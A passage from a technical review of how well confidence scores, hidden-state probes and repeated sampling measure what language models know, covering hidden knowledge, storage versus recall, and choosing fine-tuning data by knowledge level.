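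A perfect estimator scores 1 on this scale, but an uninformative one can also score well. If half the answers are right, giving every answer a confidence of 0.5 scores 0.75. At any other accuracy, giving every answer a confidence equal to that accuracy scores at least as well. The table shows averages over six models with roughly 3 to 15 billion parameters.

| Estimator | MMLU (multiple choice) | Tool calls | Summaries of papers |
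|---|---|---|---|
| Raw answer probability | 0.72 | 0.53 | 0.66 |
| Recalibrated answer probability | 0.79 | 0.78 | 0.77 |
| Best ACUTE probe | 0.83 | 0.88 | 0.78 |

Raw answer probability was a worse predictor than a suitable constant on all three tasks. Recalibrating it on labelled examples was enough to achieve about two thirds of ACUTE's gain on MMLU, 70% on tool calls and nearly all on summaries. Developers who compare a trained probe only with raw confidence would wrongly credit the probe with the gain from recalibration.

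MMLU offers the fairest comparison because its answers are a single token. On the other two tasks, the baseline penalises long outputs, which recalibration can't undo. MMLU still shows a statistically significant gain of 0.04. At high thresholds, where accepting a wrong answer is penalised most heavily, the gain was 0.06. None of the three tasks requires a model to recall a fact without listed options.

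### Transfer and labels

A probe trained on one dataset may do badly on another, as Nguyen's question classifier did. When Wang and colleagues trained their detectors on one dataset and tested them on another, the after-answer version of GRADE transferred best. The before-answer version and the hidden-state probe lost considerable accuracy, even between Natural Questions and TriviaQA, which both ask for single facts. The before-answer version had scored highest on those two sets when trained and tested on the same dataset, so that result is a poor guide to which detector would do best in use.

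GRADE also did not consistently outperform the hidden-state probe when only the prompt changed. Wang and colleagues trained both methods on questions without a retrieved document and tested them on questions with one. On HotpotQA, GRADE had an AUROC of 0.842, compared with 0.673 for the probe. On TriviaQA, the probe was slightly ahead, with an AUROC of 0.817 to GRADE's 0.809.

The number of labels needed varies by task. On tool calls with a Gemma model, ACUTE probes trained on 25 labelled examples outperformed answer probability recalibrated on 1,000. This is encouraging where answer probability ranks outputs badly, but the result covers only one model and one task, and the main ACUTE results do not test transfer to other tasks.

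Testing a probe may take more labels than training it. If a probe's true AUROC is 0.80, an estimate from 100 answers, half of them correct, has a standard error of about 0.04, which is as large as many of the gains in these studies. A developer would also need fresh labels for each new kind of question.

Probes seem to rank answers better than output confidence in some cases. In the selective-prediction tests by Phillips and colleagues, a probe that read the hidden states before the model answered had a smaller gap to the oracle than length-normalised likelihood in 9 of 12 cases. But the probe had been trained on labelled questions from the same datasets, and results from Ashuach and colleagues suggest that much of what it learned was probably which subjects are hard. That information is useful to a developer whose users keep asking similar questions. If the questions change, it may help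 less, while output confidence is still computed from the model's response to each new question.

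## Facts a model holds but fails to state

Low confidence in a wrong answer is appropriate, but it can misleadingly suggest that the model lacks the fact. Suppose a model answers the Tylenol question with "ibuprofen" and gives it a probability of 0.45. The score correctly indicates that the answer is doubtful, but it doesn't show whether the right answer is stored in the model's parameters. If it is, the model knows the fact in the loosest of the three senses described at the start, and some reasoning or a different question might elicit it.

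### Knowledge as a ranking of candidates

*Inside-Out* (Gekhman, Ben David et al., 2025) looks for such facts by scoring many candidate answers to each question. It pairs every correct candidate with every incorrect one and measures the model's knowledge of the fact, K, as the share of pairs in which the correct candidate scores higher. If K is 1, the model knows the fact fully.

K depends on the scores used to compute it. The study uses three external scores, which rely only on token probabilities: the probability of the candidate answer, its length-normalised version, and P(True). The internal score comes from a probe that predicts correctness from the model's hidden states after the question and the candidate answer. A model has "hidden knowledge" if the internal score gives a significantly higher average K than any external score.

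The table shows made-up scores for the Tylenol question.

| Candidate | Correct? | Answer probability | Probe score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ibuprofen | No | 0.45 | 0.30 |
| Acetaminophen | Yes | 0.25 | 0.62 |
| Aspirin | No | 0.15 | 0.12 |
| Naproxen | No | 0.06 | 0.09 |
| Paracetamol | Yes | 0.02 | 0.41 |

Two correct and three incorrect candidates make six pairs of one correct and one incorrect answer. By answer probability, acetaminophen ranks above aspirin and naproxen but below ibuprofen, and paracetamol ranks below all three, so K is 2/6 = 0.33. The probe ranks both correct names above all the incorrect ones, so its K is 1. This model would usually answer "ibuprofen", although its hidden states contain enough information to rank the correct answers first.

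K works like an AUROC computed within a single question, so being lower on hard questions doesn't by itself raise a score's K, as it could raise a score's results in many of the earlier comparisons.

### Hidden knowledge in three models

Gekhman and colleagues tested Llama 3 8B, Mistral 7B and Gemma 2 9B on roughly 1,700 questions about a person's spouse, a product's manufacturer, an artist's record label or a book's author. Each model gave its most probable answer and then 1,000 more, sampled at temperature 1. A larger model from another family graded the answers. On 64% of questions, none of the answers matched the reference answer word for word, so the researchers added the reference answer to the set.

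The probe had a higher K than every external score for all three models and all four kinds of question. Its K was on average 40% higher than the best external score's (14% higher for Llama and 57% for Gemma). The best external score was always P(True), so one short extra call to the model, without any labels, can recover some of the knowledge that answer probability misses.

The probe had one advantage in this comparison, because it was trained on 2,000 labelled questions of the same four kinds, while the external scores had no training. The definition also requires the internal score to beat every possible external score, and the study tried only a few. A classifier trained on token probabilities might narrow the gap, but a better internal score might widen it, since the probe is only a linear function of one layer.

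One example is the question "Which company is Volvo B58 produced by?" The B58 is a bus made by Volvo Buses, but BMW makes an engine with the same name. Gemma gave "BMW" a probability of 0.761 and "Volvo" 0.012. K was 3/8 with answer probability, 5/8 with P(True) and 8/8 with the probe, which ranked every correct answer above every incorrect one. But the probe's highest score, for "Volvo Buses", was only 0.465, so a system that accepted answers scoring above 0.5 would have rejected every candidate.

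### Answers that a model almost never generates

On 56% of the questions, all 1,000 of the model's samples were wrong. In some of these cases, which make up 9% of all questions, the probe ranked the added reference answer above every wrong candidate. That share drops to 7.2% when counting only reference answers with an answer probability below 0.01.

Luck probably explains few of these cases. Judging by the number of answers graded, the spouse questions averaged more than 200 distinct candidates each, and with that many, a random score would rank the right one first less than 1% of the time. The Volvo question had only six candidates, so luck matters more there. The probe also can't simply have favoured probable answers, because these reference answers were so improbable. It might have responded to a difference in form, since the reference answers came from a database and the other candidates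 came from the model.

If the probe can recognise right answers, a system could sample many answers and choose the one with the highest probe score. The table shows the accuracy of this method and several others.

| How the system chooses its answer | Llama 3 8B | Mistral 7B | Gemma 2 9B | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most probable token at each step | 22.1% | 18.8% | 22.7% | 21.2% |
| Sample with the highest answer probability | 23.6% | 20.0% | 23.2% | 22.3% |
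| Sample with the highest probe score | 25.4% | 22.0% | 23.7% | 23.7% |
| Highest probe score, reference answer added | 34.5% | 33.9% | 27.6% | 32.0% |
| Correctness oracle choosing among the samples | 44.2% | 38.9% | 49.8% | 44.3% |

With 1,000 samples, the probe gains 2.5 percentage points over a single answer, about 11% of the oracle's gain. Answer probability alone gains 1.1 points. Adding the reference answer to the samples gives the probe another 8.3 points, but a deployed system has no reference answer to add. Gemma, which had the most hidden knowledge by the K measure, gains the least from the probe. A model can have a high K and still choose the wrong answer, because this only takes one wrong candidate scoring above all the correct ones.

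### Probable tokens that the model did not choose

*Are LLMs Really Not Knowledgeable?* (Tao, Wang and colleagues, 2024) uses a simpler test that needs no probe. In its example, a model names Seattle as the capital of Washington State but also gives "Olympia", the right answer, a high probability. The paper's measure, Hits@k, is the share of questions for which one of the k most probable tokens matches the right answer.

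For Llama 3 8B on general-knowledge questions, Hits@1 was 17.2%. The paper's appendix reports Hits@5 of 37% to 48%, depending on how popular the subject was, but its main text reports 57.9%. Hits@100 was 87% to 91%. Tao and colleagues conclude that models store far more facts than they state in their answers.

Hits@k is weak evidence that a model holds a fact it fails to state, especially when k is large. A token counts as a match if it shares three consecutive letters with the right answer, so "the" would match "Netherlands". Even with exact matching, a model that knew only the names of the 50 US state capitals, and not which state each belongs to, could spread its probability evenly over them, and every right answer would be among the top 50. K is a stricter measure because it requires the right answer to rank above the wrong ones.

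Their second experiment required complete answers. The prompt allowed models to reply "unsure", and when a model was about to do so, the researchers blocked that word and similar uninformative tokens and let it continue from the next most probable one. On questions about popular subjects, this raised accuracy from 11.2% to 23.0% for Llama 3 70B, from 9.8% to 13.6% for Llama 3 8B, and from 16.5% to only 16.7% for Mistral 7B.

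More than half of Llama 3 8B's original replies were uninformative. Blocking them led to a gain of 3.8 points, which means it produced a right answer in fewer than 8% of those cases. Low confidence was therefore a good reason for this model to decline. The larger Llama seems to have withheld more correct answers.

### Storage and recall in larger models

*Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David et al., 2026) uses only a model's replies to test whether it has stored a fact, so the study could include commercial models. It ran three tests on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia, such as that Oasis played their first gig at the Boardwalk club, and graded more than 4 million responses from 13 models. Each model answered every question eight times and passed if more than half of the gradable answers were right.

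- **Encoding**, meaning storage in the parameters. The model reads the article up to the point where the answer appears, then completes the sentence or answers a question about it, without reasoning. Passing either task is enough.
- **Direct recall.** Without the article or any reasoning, the model answers two wordings of "Where did Oasis play their first gig?" and two of the reversed question, which asks for the band that first played at the Boardwalk club. It must pass all four.
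- **Recall with reasoning.** The model answers the same four questions but can reason first.

| Share of all facts | Gemma 3 27B | GPT-5 mini | GPT-5 | Gemini 3 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stored and recalled directly | 36.2% | 43.5% | 61.6% | 72.2% |
| Stored, recalled only with reasoning | 8.6% | 20.3% | 21.5% | 14.9% |
| Stored, not recalled even with reasoning | 31.6% | 19.0% | 12.2% | 10.9% |
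| Not stored (approximate) | 24% | 17% | 5% | 2% |

GPT-5 stored about 95% of the facts and Gemini 3 Pro about 98%. Without reasoning, GPT-5 stored but failed to recall 34% of all facts, and Gemini 3 Pro 26% (the paper's introduction gives a range of 25% to 33%). In the Gemma 3 family, the share of facts that the model neither stored nor worked out fell from 85% at 1 billion parameters to 23% at 27 billion, while the share stored but not recalled rose from 13% to 32%.

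Part of the gap between storage and recall comes from the definitions, because a model needs to pass only one of two tasks to count as storing a fact, but all four to count as recalling it. If a model had an independent 90% chance of passing each task, it would appear to store 1 − 0.1² = 99% of facts but recall only 0.9⁴ = 66%. Results for the same fact are correlated, so the actual effect is smaller. The gap also appears when each direction is considered separately. GPT-5 recalled 83% of the facts it had stored when the question was direct and 74% when it was reversed.

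Rare facts are much harder to recall than to store. Calderon and colleagues compared facts from the least-viewed fifth of Wikipedia pages with facts from the most-viewed fifth. GPT-5 stored 90.7% of the rare facts and 98.4% of the popular ones. It directly recalled 52.9% of the rare facts it had stored and 77.8% of the popular ones. With reasoning, recall of stored facts rose to 79.3% for rare facts and 93.8% for popular ones.

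Earlier research described a "reversal curse", in which a model that learns "A is B" can't answer the reversed question, which starts from B. But when GPT-5 could choose from listed options, it did better on reversed questions (90.7%) than on direct ones (86.0%). Calderon and colleagues conclude that models store the connection in both directions but struggle to produce the answer in one of them. The wrong options may have been easier to rule out in the reversed questions, which would weaken this conclusion. With reasoning and no options, GPT-5 reached 95% on direct questions and 93% on reversed ones.

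### Asking the same question in other words

A model that answers a question wrongly may also answer it correctly when someone rewords it. *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (Kim, Gal and colleagues, 2026) defines knowledge as accessible if any equivalent wording, instruction or sampling setting elicits the right answer without giving extra information. The study tested Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 12B on TriviaQA and SimpleQA, with up to 30 rewordings per question. It calls an error a "semantic illusion" if some version of the question elicits the right answer, and a "confabulation" if none does and the model never expresses uncertainty.

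Ten rewordings were enough for fairly stable labels. With that many, 62% of the errors in the test set were semantic illusions and 36% were confabulations. When one of the instructions invited the model to say "I don't know", confabulations fell to 4%, and most of the rest became expressions of uncertainty.

Rewording questions can change many individual answers without changing average accuracy, if it fixes some answers and spoils others. Calderon and colleagues found no significant effect of wording in 104 statistical tests, but their results do not rule this out. They compared two styles of question, one close to the source text and one more natural, and tested whether one style did better overall.

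### Hints and lucky guesses

These tests might overstate what models store, because an article or a rewording may contain a hint, and repeated attempts give the model more chances to guess correctly.

Calderon and colleagues tried to exclude facts that a model could guess from the article. They also checked that the answer did not appear earlier in the text, and required most of a model's responses to be right. Gemma 3 1B was given the same articles but appeared to store only about 15% of the facts, so the answer can't usually have been obvious from the text. A larger model might still be better at guessing it.

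They also found that in models trained to reason, reasoning recovered 40% to 65% of the facts a model had stored but not recalled directly. Across all the models, it recovered at most about 20% of the facts a model had not stored. They take this as evidence that reasoning helps models find stored facts rather than work them out. But the same difference could appear if the storage test partly selected facts that are easy to guess.

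Kim and colleagues checked their rewordings for hints by measuring how much each one changed the probability of the right answer. The average change was close to zero for both semantic illusions and confabulations, which rules out a general tendency to give hints. However, a single helpful rewording is enough to reclassify an error.

The check doesn't rule out lucky guesses. A model that picked at random from 20 plausible names on each of 30 attempts would name the right one at least once 79% of the time. For a typical semantic illusion, Gemma answered 17% of the rewordings correctly and Llama 13%. These rates are higher than the 5% expected from a random choice among 20 names, but a random choice among six to eight would match them. For some of the facts this test counts as accessible, the model may therefore have only narrowed the answer to a short list of candidates.

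### How the choice of oracle changes the remedy

A correctness oracle shows that an answer is wrong but not whether the model has stored the right one. The system must look up a fact that the model hasn't stored, but reasoning or a different question may be enough to recover one that it has. The table applies GPT-5's results to 1,000 facts, assuming lookups always succeed and the system tries reasoning before a lookup whenever the oracle indicates that it should.

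| What the oracle knows | Facts sent to reasoning | Facts looked up |
|---|---|---|
| Whether the direct answer is wrong | 0 | 384 |
| Also whether the model has stored the fact | 337 | 169 |
| The result of every action | 225 | 159 |

Knowing which facts the model has stored more than halves the number of lookups, but 122 of the 337 attempts at reasoning fail. Reasoning recovers only 21% of the facts that Gemma 3 27B stores but doesn't recall directly, so most of the extra reasoning would be wasted. It is therefore more useful to know whether reasoning will work than whether the model has stored the fact.

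Kim and colleagues' results also suggest that semantic illusions and confabulations need different remedies. Methods that rely on uncertainty corrected about 30% of the semantic illusions they detected but only 4% of the confabulations. Methods that supplied outside information corrected about 20% of confabulations, though they too did better on semantic illusions.

Even when a model has stored a fact, looking it up may be better than reasoning, because finding and reading one passage can take less time than generating a long chain of reasoning. Reasoning is a better option when the system has no reliable documents to search.

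A deployed system also can't run these storage tests on a new question, because each test requires the right answer. Gekhman and colleagues add it to the candidate answers, Calderon and colleagues use it to grade the completed sentence, and Kim and colleagues use it to identify a successful rewording. Without it, a system that rewords a question ten times can detect only that the replies differ. Taking the most common reply would often fail, since fewer than one in five rewordings of a typical semantic illusion produce the right answer.

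A developer can use labelled questions to find out which remedy suits each kind of question. With reasoning, GPT-5 answers reversed questions nearly as well as direct ones, but it still fails to recall about a fifth of the rare facts it has stored. A developer could therefore use reasoning for reversed questions and a lookup for questions about obscure subjects.

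## Choosing training examples by what the model already knows

Developers who assemble questions for fine-tuning, the further training that turns a pretrained model into an assistant, already have the correct answers, which a deployed system lacks. They can therefore use the repeated-sampling oracle described at the start. It requires generating and grading many answers for each training example, but developers do this work once and no user waits for it. Confidence is useful here only if it selects training examples nearly as well with less computation.

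### Four levels of knowledge

Developers have a reason to check what a model already knows, because training it on facts it doesn't know may teach it to make up answers. Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024), in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, tested this on PaLM 2-S, a pretrained Google model. Their questions, such as "Where is Paris located?", came from a set based on the Wikidata database. They asked the model each question with ten different prompts, each containing four worked examples. For each prompt, the model gave its most probable answer and 16 more sampled at temperature 0.5. This produced 170 answers per question and more than 15 million in total.

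| Level | The 10 most probable answers | The 160 sampled answers | Share of questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| HighlyKnown | All right | Not used | 24% |
| MaybeKnown | Some right | Not used | 23% |
| WeaklyKnown | None right | Some right | 17% |
| Unknown | None right | None right | 36% |

A model may still store some of the Unknown facts, as the tests of hidden knowledge showed. But after fine-tuning on other questions, PaLM 2-S answered at most 3.2% of the Unknown test questions correctly, so the label still identifies facts that the model can't readily use.

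### What happens when a model trains on unknown facts

Gekhman and colleagues then fine-tuned the model on sets of equal size that contained different shares of Unknown facts. The model learned these facts much more slowly than the others. If training stopped when accuracy on separate development questions peaked, after 5 to 10 passes through the data, the Unknown examples did almost no harm, and removing them hardly changed the results. After 50 passes, when the model had memorised the whole set, they did considerable harm. A straight line fitted to all the runs gives

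accuracy (%) = 36.9 + 7.3 · k − 8.3 · u,

where k is the share of the training set made up of known facts that the model has learned to answer, and u is the same for Unknown facts. The line is only approximate. For a half-known, half-unknown set learned in full, it predicts 36.4%, and the measured accuracy was 38.8%. A similar line, with smaller coefficients of 3.2 and −3.0, fitted results on kinds of question that were absent from the training set.

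The table shows the results of training on examples from a single level. The "natural mix" has the same share of each level as the first table.

| Training set | Accuracy, stopped early | Accuracy after 50 passes | Accuracy on HighlyKnown facts after 50 passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| HighlyKnown | 40.5% | 40.0% | 98.4% |
| MaybeKnown | 43.6% | 43.2% | 97.5% |
| WeaklyKnown | 39.2% | 35.4% | 73.5% |
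| Unknown | 37.5% | 25.8% | 55.8% |
| Natural mix | 43.5% | 41.8% | 95.5% |

Training on Unknown facts made the model fail on many facts it had previously answered reliably. Training on MaybeKnown facts gave higher overall accuracy than training on the facts the model knew best. In this experiment, though, the natural mix did as well as the MaybeKnown set when training stopped early, so sorting the facts had no added benefit in that case. Gekhman and colleagues point out that early stopping may work less well when a training set covers many tasks, each with its own best stopping point.

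Later studies have tried to explain the damage. *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* (2026) rebuilds the experiment and treats the damage as forgetting, which it measures on HighlyKnown facts kept out of the training set. *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025) cites evidence that learning a new fact makes that fact's answer more probable even in unrelated contexts.

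Becker, Kemmler and colleagues (2026), in *Stick to What You Know*, found a related effect in ordinary assistant training. They split the answers in a set of crowd-written conversations into single claims and tested which ones Qwen 3 4B could recall before fine-tuning. They then trained it on versions of the answers in which it could recall all, half or none of the factual claims. When the resulting models wrote biographies, Wikipedia supported 51.8%, 39.5% and 39.1% of their claims, respectively. Almost all of the improvement came from removing the remaining half of the claims the model couldn't recall, whereas the effect found with short questions was linear.

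The training sets had the same number of refusals, but the model trained only on known claims declined to write 214 of 500 biographies, compared with 13 and 4 for the other two models. Some of its higher accuracy therefore probably comes from skipping people it knew little about.

### Replacing unknown answers with "I don't know"

A developer can use Unknown facts to teach the model to decline, instead of removing them. Gekhman and colleagues replaced the answers to the Unknown questions, which made up half of a training set, with "I don't know". The model then answered 58.7% of the test questions and got 61.8% of those right, while a model trained on the original answers attempted every question and got 43.0% right. With the replaced answers, training for longer no longer reduced accuracy on the questions the model answered.

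Training on the relabelled set lowered the share of all questions answered correctly from 43.0% to 36.3%. By the perfect-ordering bound, a correctness oracle that declined the same share of the original model's answers would have reached 73.3% accuracy on the rest. The relabelled set achieved about 62% of that possible gain in accuracy on answered questions.

### Knowledge-weighted fine-tuning

*What Models Know, How Well They Know It* (2026) presents a method that uses degrees of knowledge instead of a yes-or-no label.

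1. The pretrained model answers each training question five times at temperature 0.7, each time with three newly chosen worked examples in the prompt.
2. A larger model, Gemma 3 12B, compares each answer with the reference.
3. The knowledge score s is the share of the five answers that are right.
4. During fine-tuning, the loss on each example is multiplied by (5s + 1)/6, so a fact the model always gets right has a weight of 1 and one it never gets right has a weight of 1/6.
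5. If s is 0, the training answer ends with a special "I don't know" token, placed after the reference answer.

The model learns to give an answer and then flag it as doubtful with a token. A developer can block that token if users don't need the warning.

The score depends heavily on the grader. The Gemma judge agreed with a human on 93% to 94% of answers, whereas exact string matching agreed on 63% to 71%. On SciQ, a set of science questions, exact matching scored 40.0% of the training questions as 0, while the judge scored 14.4% as 0. Poor grading therefore trains the model to have low confidence in many facts it knows.

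The main tests used Llama 3.2 3B and compared the method with the earlier R-Tuning method, which sorts examples only into known and unknown. HaluEval contains general questions, and MedQA contains medical questions. The last column is calculated from the published accuracy, false-flag rate and precision.

| Questions | Method | Accuracy | Right answers flagged | Wrong answers flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
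| HaluEval | R-Tuning | 30.3% | 50.2% | 90% |
| HaluEval | Knowledge-weighted | 29.8% | 11.4% | 56% |
| MedQA | R-Tuning | 19.7% | 75.3% | 90% |
| MedQA | Knowledge-weighted | 18.5% | 21.6% | 51% |
| SciQ | R-Tuning | 64.6% | 44.4% | 74% |
| SciQ | Knowledge-weighted | 62.6% | 3.7% | 22% |

Knowledge weighting greatly reduced unnecessary warnings but missed many more errors. The share of wrong answers flagged minus the share of right answers flagged gives a rough measure of how well the flag separates them. By this measure, knowledge weighting did better on HaluEval (45 points versus 39) and MedQA (29 versus 14) but worse on SciQ (19 versus 29).

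The paper's summary score also shows a clear advantage for knowledge weighting over ordinary fine-tuning only on HaluEval. The score multiplies two versions of accuracy, one with partial credit for flagging wrong answers and one with a partial penalty for flagging right ones, and averages the product over different sizes of credit and penalty. A model that never flags anything therefore scores its accuracy squared. On SciQ, ordinary fine-tuning has an accuracy of 62.7% and would score 39.3, compared with 38.1 for knowledge weighting and 9.9 for R-Tuning. On MedQA, ordinary fine-tuning would score 4.2, compared with 4.3 for knowledge weighting. On HaluEval, it would score 9.6, compared with 11.3 for knowledge weighting.

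The weights themselves seem to help. Giving every example the same weight while keeping the token roughly doubled the share of right answers that were flagged on all three datasets. Keeping the weights but removing the token gave slightly higher average accuracy than ordinary fine-tuning (39.2% versus 38.0% for Llama, and 41.2% versus 39.8% for Qwen2.5 3B).

None of the main comparisons replaces the sampled score with the model's confidence. The closest comparison is with SEAL, which needs no repeated sampling. During training, SEAL compares the model's most probable token with the reference token and, if they differ, moves part of the target probability to an "I don't know" token. SEAL's summary scores on the three datasets were equal to or higher than those of knowledge weighting. But the evaluation counted every SEAL answer containing the "I don't know" token as wrong, so it didn't penalize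 SEAL for flagging answers that might have been right. SEAL's accuracy was also about 4 points lower on two datasets unlike the training questions. The comparison therefore doesn't show whether a signal that takes less compute could replace the sampled score.

### How confidence compares with sampled knowledge

Zhou, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *When to Trust Context*, compared the two directly while studying when a model should believe a document that contradicts its own answer. They sampled 32 answers to each question at temperature 0.5 and called a fact Highly Known if at least 85% were right. The confidence score came from a single closed-book answer. Across five models, they report that

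P(Highly Known | confidence ≥ 0.90) > 0.88,

and that the figure exceeds 0.95 when the threshold is 0.95.

For GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 70B, confidence was the length-normalised probability of the answer, which requires no extra sampling. Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Claude Haiku 3.5 don't provide token probabilities, so Zhou and colleagues sampled 16 more answers and used the share that agreed with the first. The result for those two models therefore doesn't show how well confidence works when measured without extra sampling.

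The formula gives the share of confident answers that concern Highly Known facts, but the number of Highly Known facts a filter would miss depends on the share of them that the model answers confidently. For example, if 500 of 1,000 facts are Highly Known, and 500 answers pass the threshold, of which 440 concern Highly Known facts, the probability is 0.88 and the filter misses 60 Highly Known facts. If only 100 answers pass and 88 concern Highly Known facts, the probability is still 0.88, but the filter misses 412. Zhou and colleagues show the distribution only in charts and don't report how many known facts fall below the threshold. In the chart for GPT-4o, most Highly Known facts are near the top of the confidence range, so the first case is probably closer for that model.

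A filter that found every Highly Known fact would not solve the developer's problem, because those facts were not the most useful ones for training PaLM 2-S, and the harmful ones were Unknown. To remove the Unknown facts but keep the MaybeKnown ones, a developer has to tell them apart among lower-confidence answers, and the published probability doesn't measure how well confidence does this.

Gekhman and colleagues also tried separating known from unknown facts with P(True), applied to the reference answer instead of the model's own. When P(True) and their sampling method labelled the same share of test questions Unknown, the fine-tuned model correctly answered many more of the questions P(True) had labelled Unknown, so P(True) had mislabelled more facts that the model could use. Sampling with fewer than ten prompts also made the labels worse. They describe the comparison as preliminary,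 and it covers one model.

### Filtering training data with confidence

Becker and colleagues ran a more practical test by comparing models trained on the output of two kinds of filter. One, called UNIT, keeps a claim in a training answer if the model gives it a high enough probability in context. Their own filter, Recall Rewrite, has another model write five questions about each claim and samples two answers to each question from the model being trained. It keeps the claim if at least two questions get a supporting answer and no more than two get a contradicting one. If too little of the training answer is left, the filter may replace it with a refusal.

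The table shows the results for 500 biographies by Qwen 3 4B. The counts of unsupported claims are calculated from the other columns.

| Training data | Biographies declined | Supported claims | Unsupported claims | Share supported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 4 | 5,061 | about 9,000 | 36.0% |
| Filtered by probability | 3 | 5,043 | about 6,100 | 45.1% |
| Filtered by sampled recall | 252 | 2,561 | about 2,000 | 56.2% |

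Filtering by probability improved the share of supported claims 45% as much as sampled recall did, and lost almost no supported claims. In a second test, with 500 varied subjects, it improved the share 61% as much. Sampled recall removed many more unsupported claims, but it also halved the number of supported ones, because the model declined to write half of the biographies. The biographies that the models did write contained about ten supported claims each, regardless of the training data. The number of unsupported claims per biography fell from about 18 to 12 with the probability filter and to 8 with sampled recall.

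These figures probably overstate how much sampling improves the estimate of knowledge, because the models that used sampled recall also learned from refusals and wrote about people who were easier to describe accurately. A fairer test would add the same number of refusals to the data filtered by probability. Filtering by probability takes less compute and already seems worthwhile for a developer who wants fewer false claims without many more refusals.

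Developers who only need to find Unknown facts can also sample less by stopping on each question as soon as one answer is right. In the 2024 dataset, this would still require all 170 answers for the 36% of questions that are Unknown, so the average would be at least 61 answers per question. Most of the sampling goes to confirming that the model doesn't know a fact, and a confident right answer can't reduce that sampling.

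### Labels without reference answers

Some training data has no reference answers, so developers may have to get grades for the model's answers from elsewhere. *Confidence Comes from Experience* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compares three sources of grades. The paper's system keeps a record of a model's past tasks, including its stated confidence and whether it succeeded. For a new task, the system looks up similar cases and uses their success rate to estimate the chance that the new answer is right. The grades go into this record and don't change the model's weights, so the results are only indirect evidence about training.

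The grades came from two sources: the correct answers or tests supplied with each task, and an independent language model that judged answers without seeing the answer key. The judge's grades matched the first source in 91.1% of cases. With the judge's grades, the system reached an AUROC of 0.871, about the same as self-consistency with ten samples, using a fifth of the computation. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the judge's grades preserved most of the value of the correct ones.

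The third source was the model's own majority answer over repeated samples, which the system treated as correct. This failed when the majority was wrong, because the record then listed confident failures as successes. On those items, estimated confidence was 0.13 to 0.25 higher than with correct grades. Across all items, AUROC fell by only 0.02 where the majority was right at least 86% of the time, but by 0.14 to 0.24 where it was often wrong. Overall, the self-graded record did worse than one with no grades.

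Like the outside judges described earlier, an independent judge may be less accurate on facts it doesn't know, and most of these tests involved reasoning, programming or tasks for AI agents. Still, self-grading would probably fail more badly in knowledge-weighted training. If a model gave the same false answer in all five samples, self-grading would give it a knowledge score of 1. Without a reference answer, that false answer would also be the training target, so the model would learn it at full weight and without the "I don't know" token.
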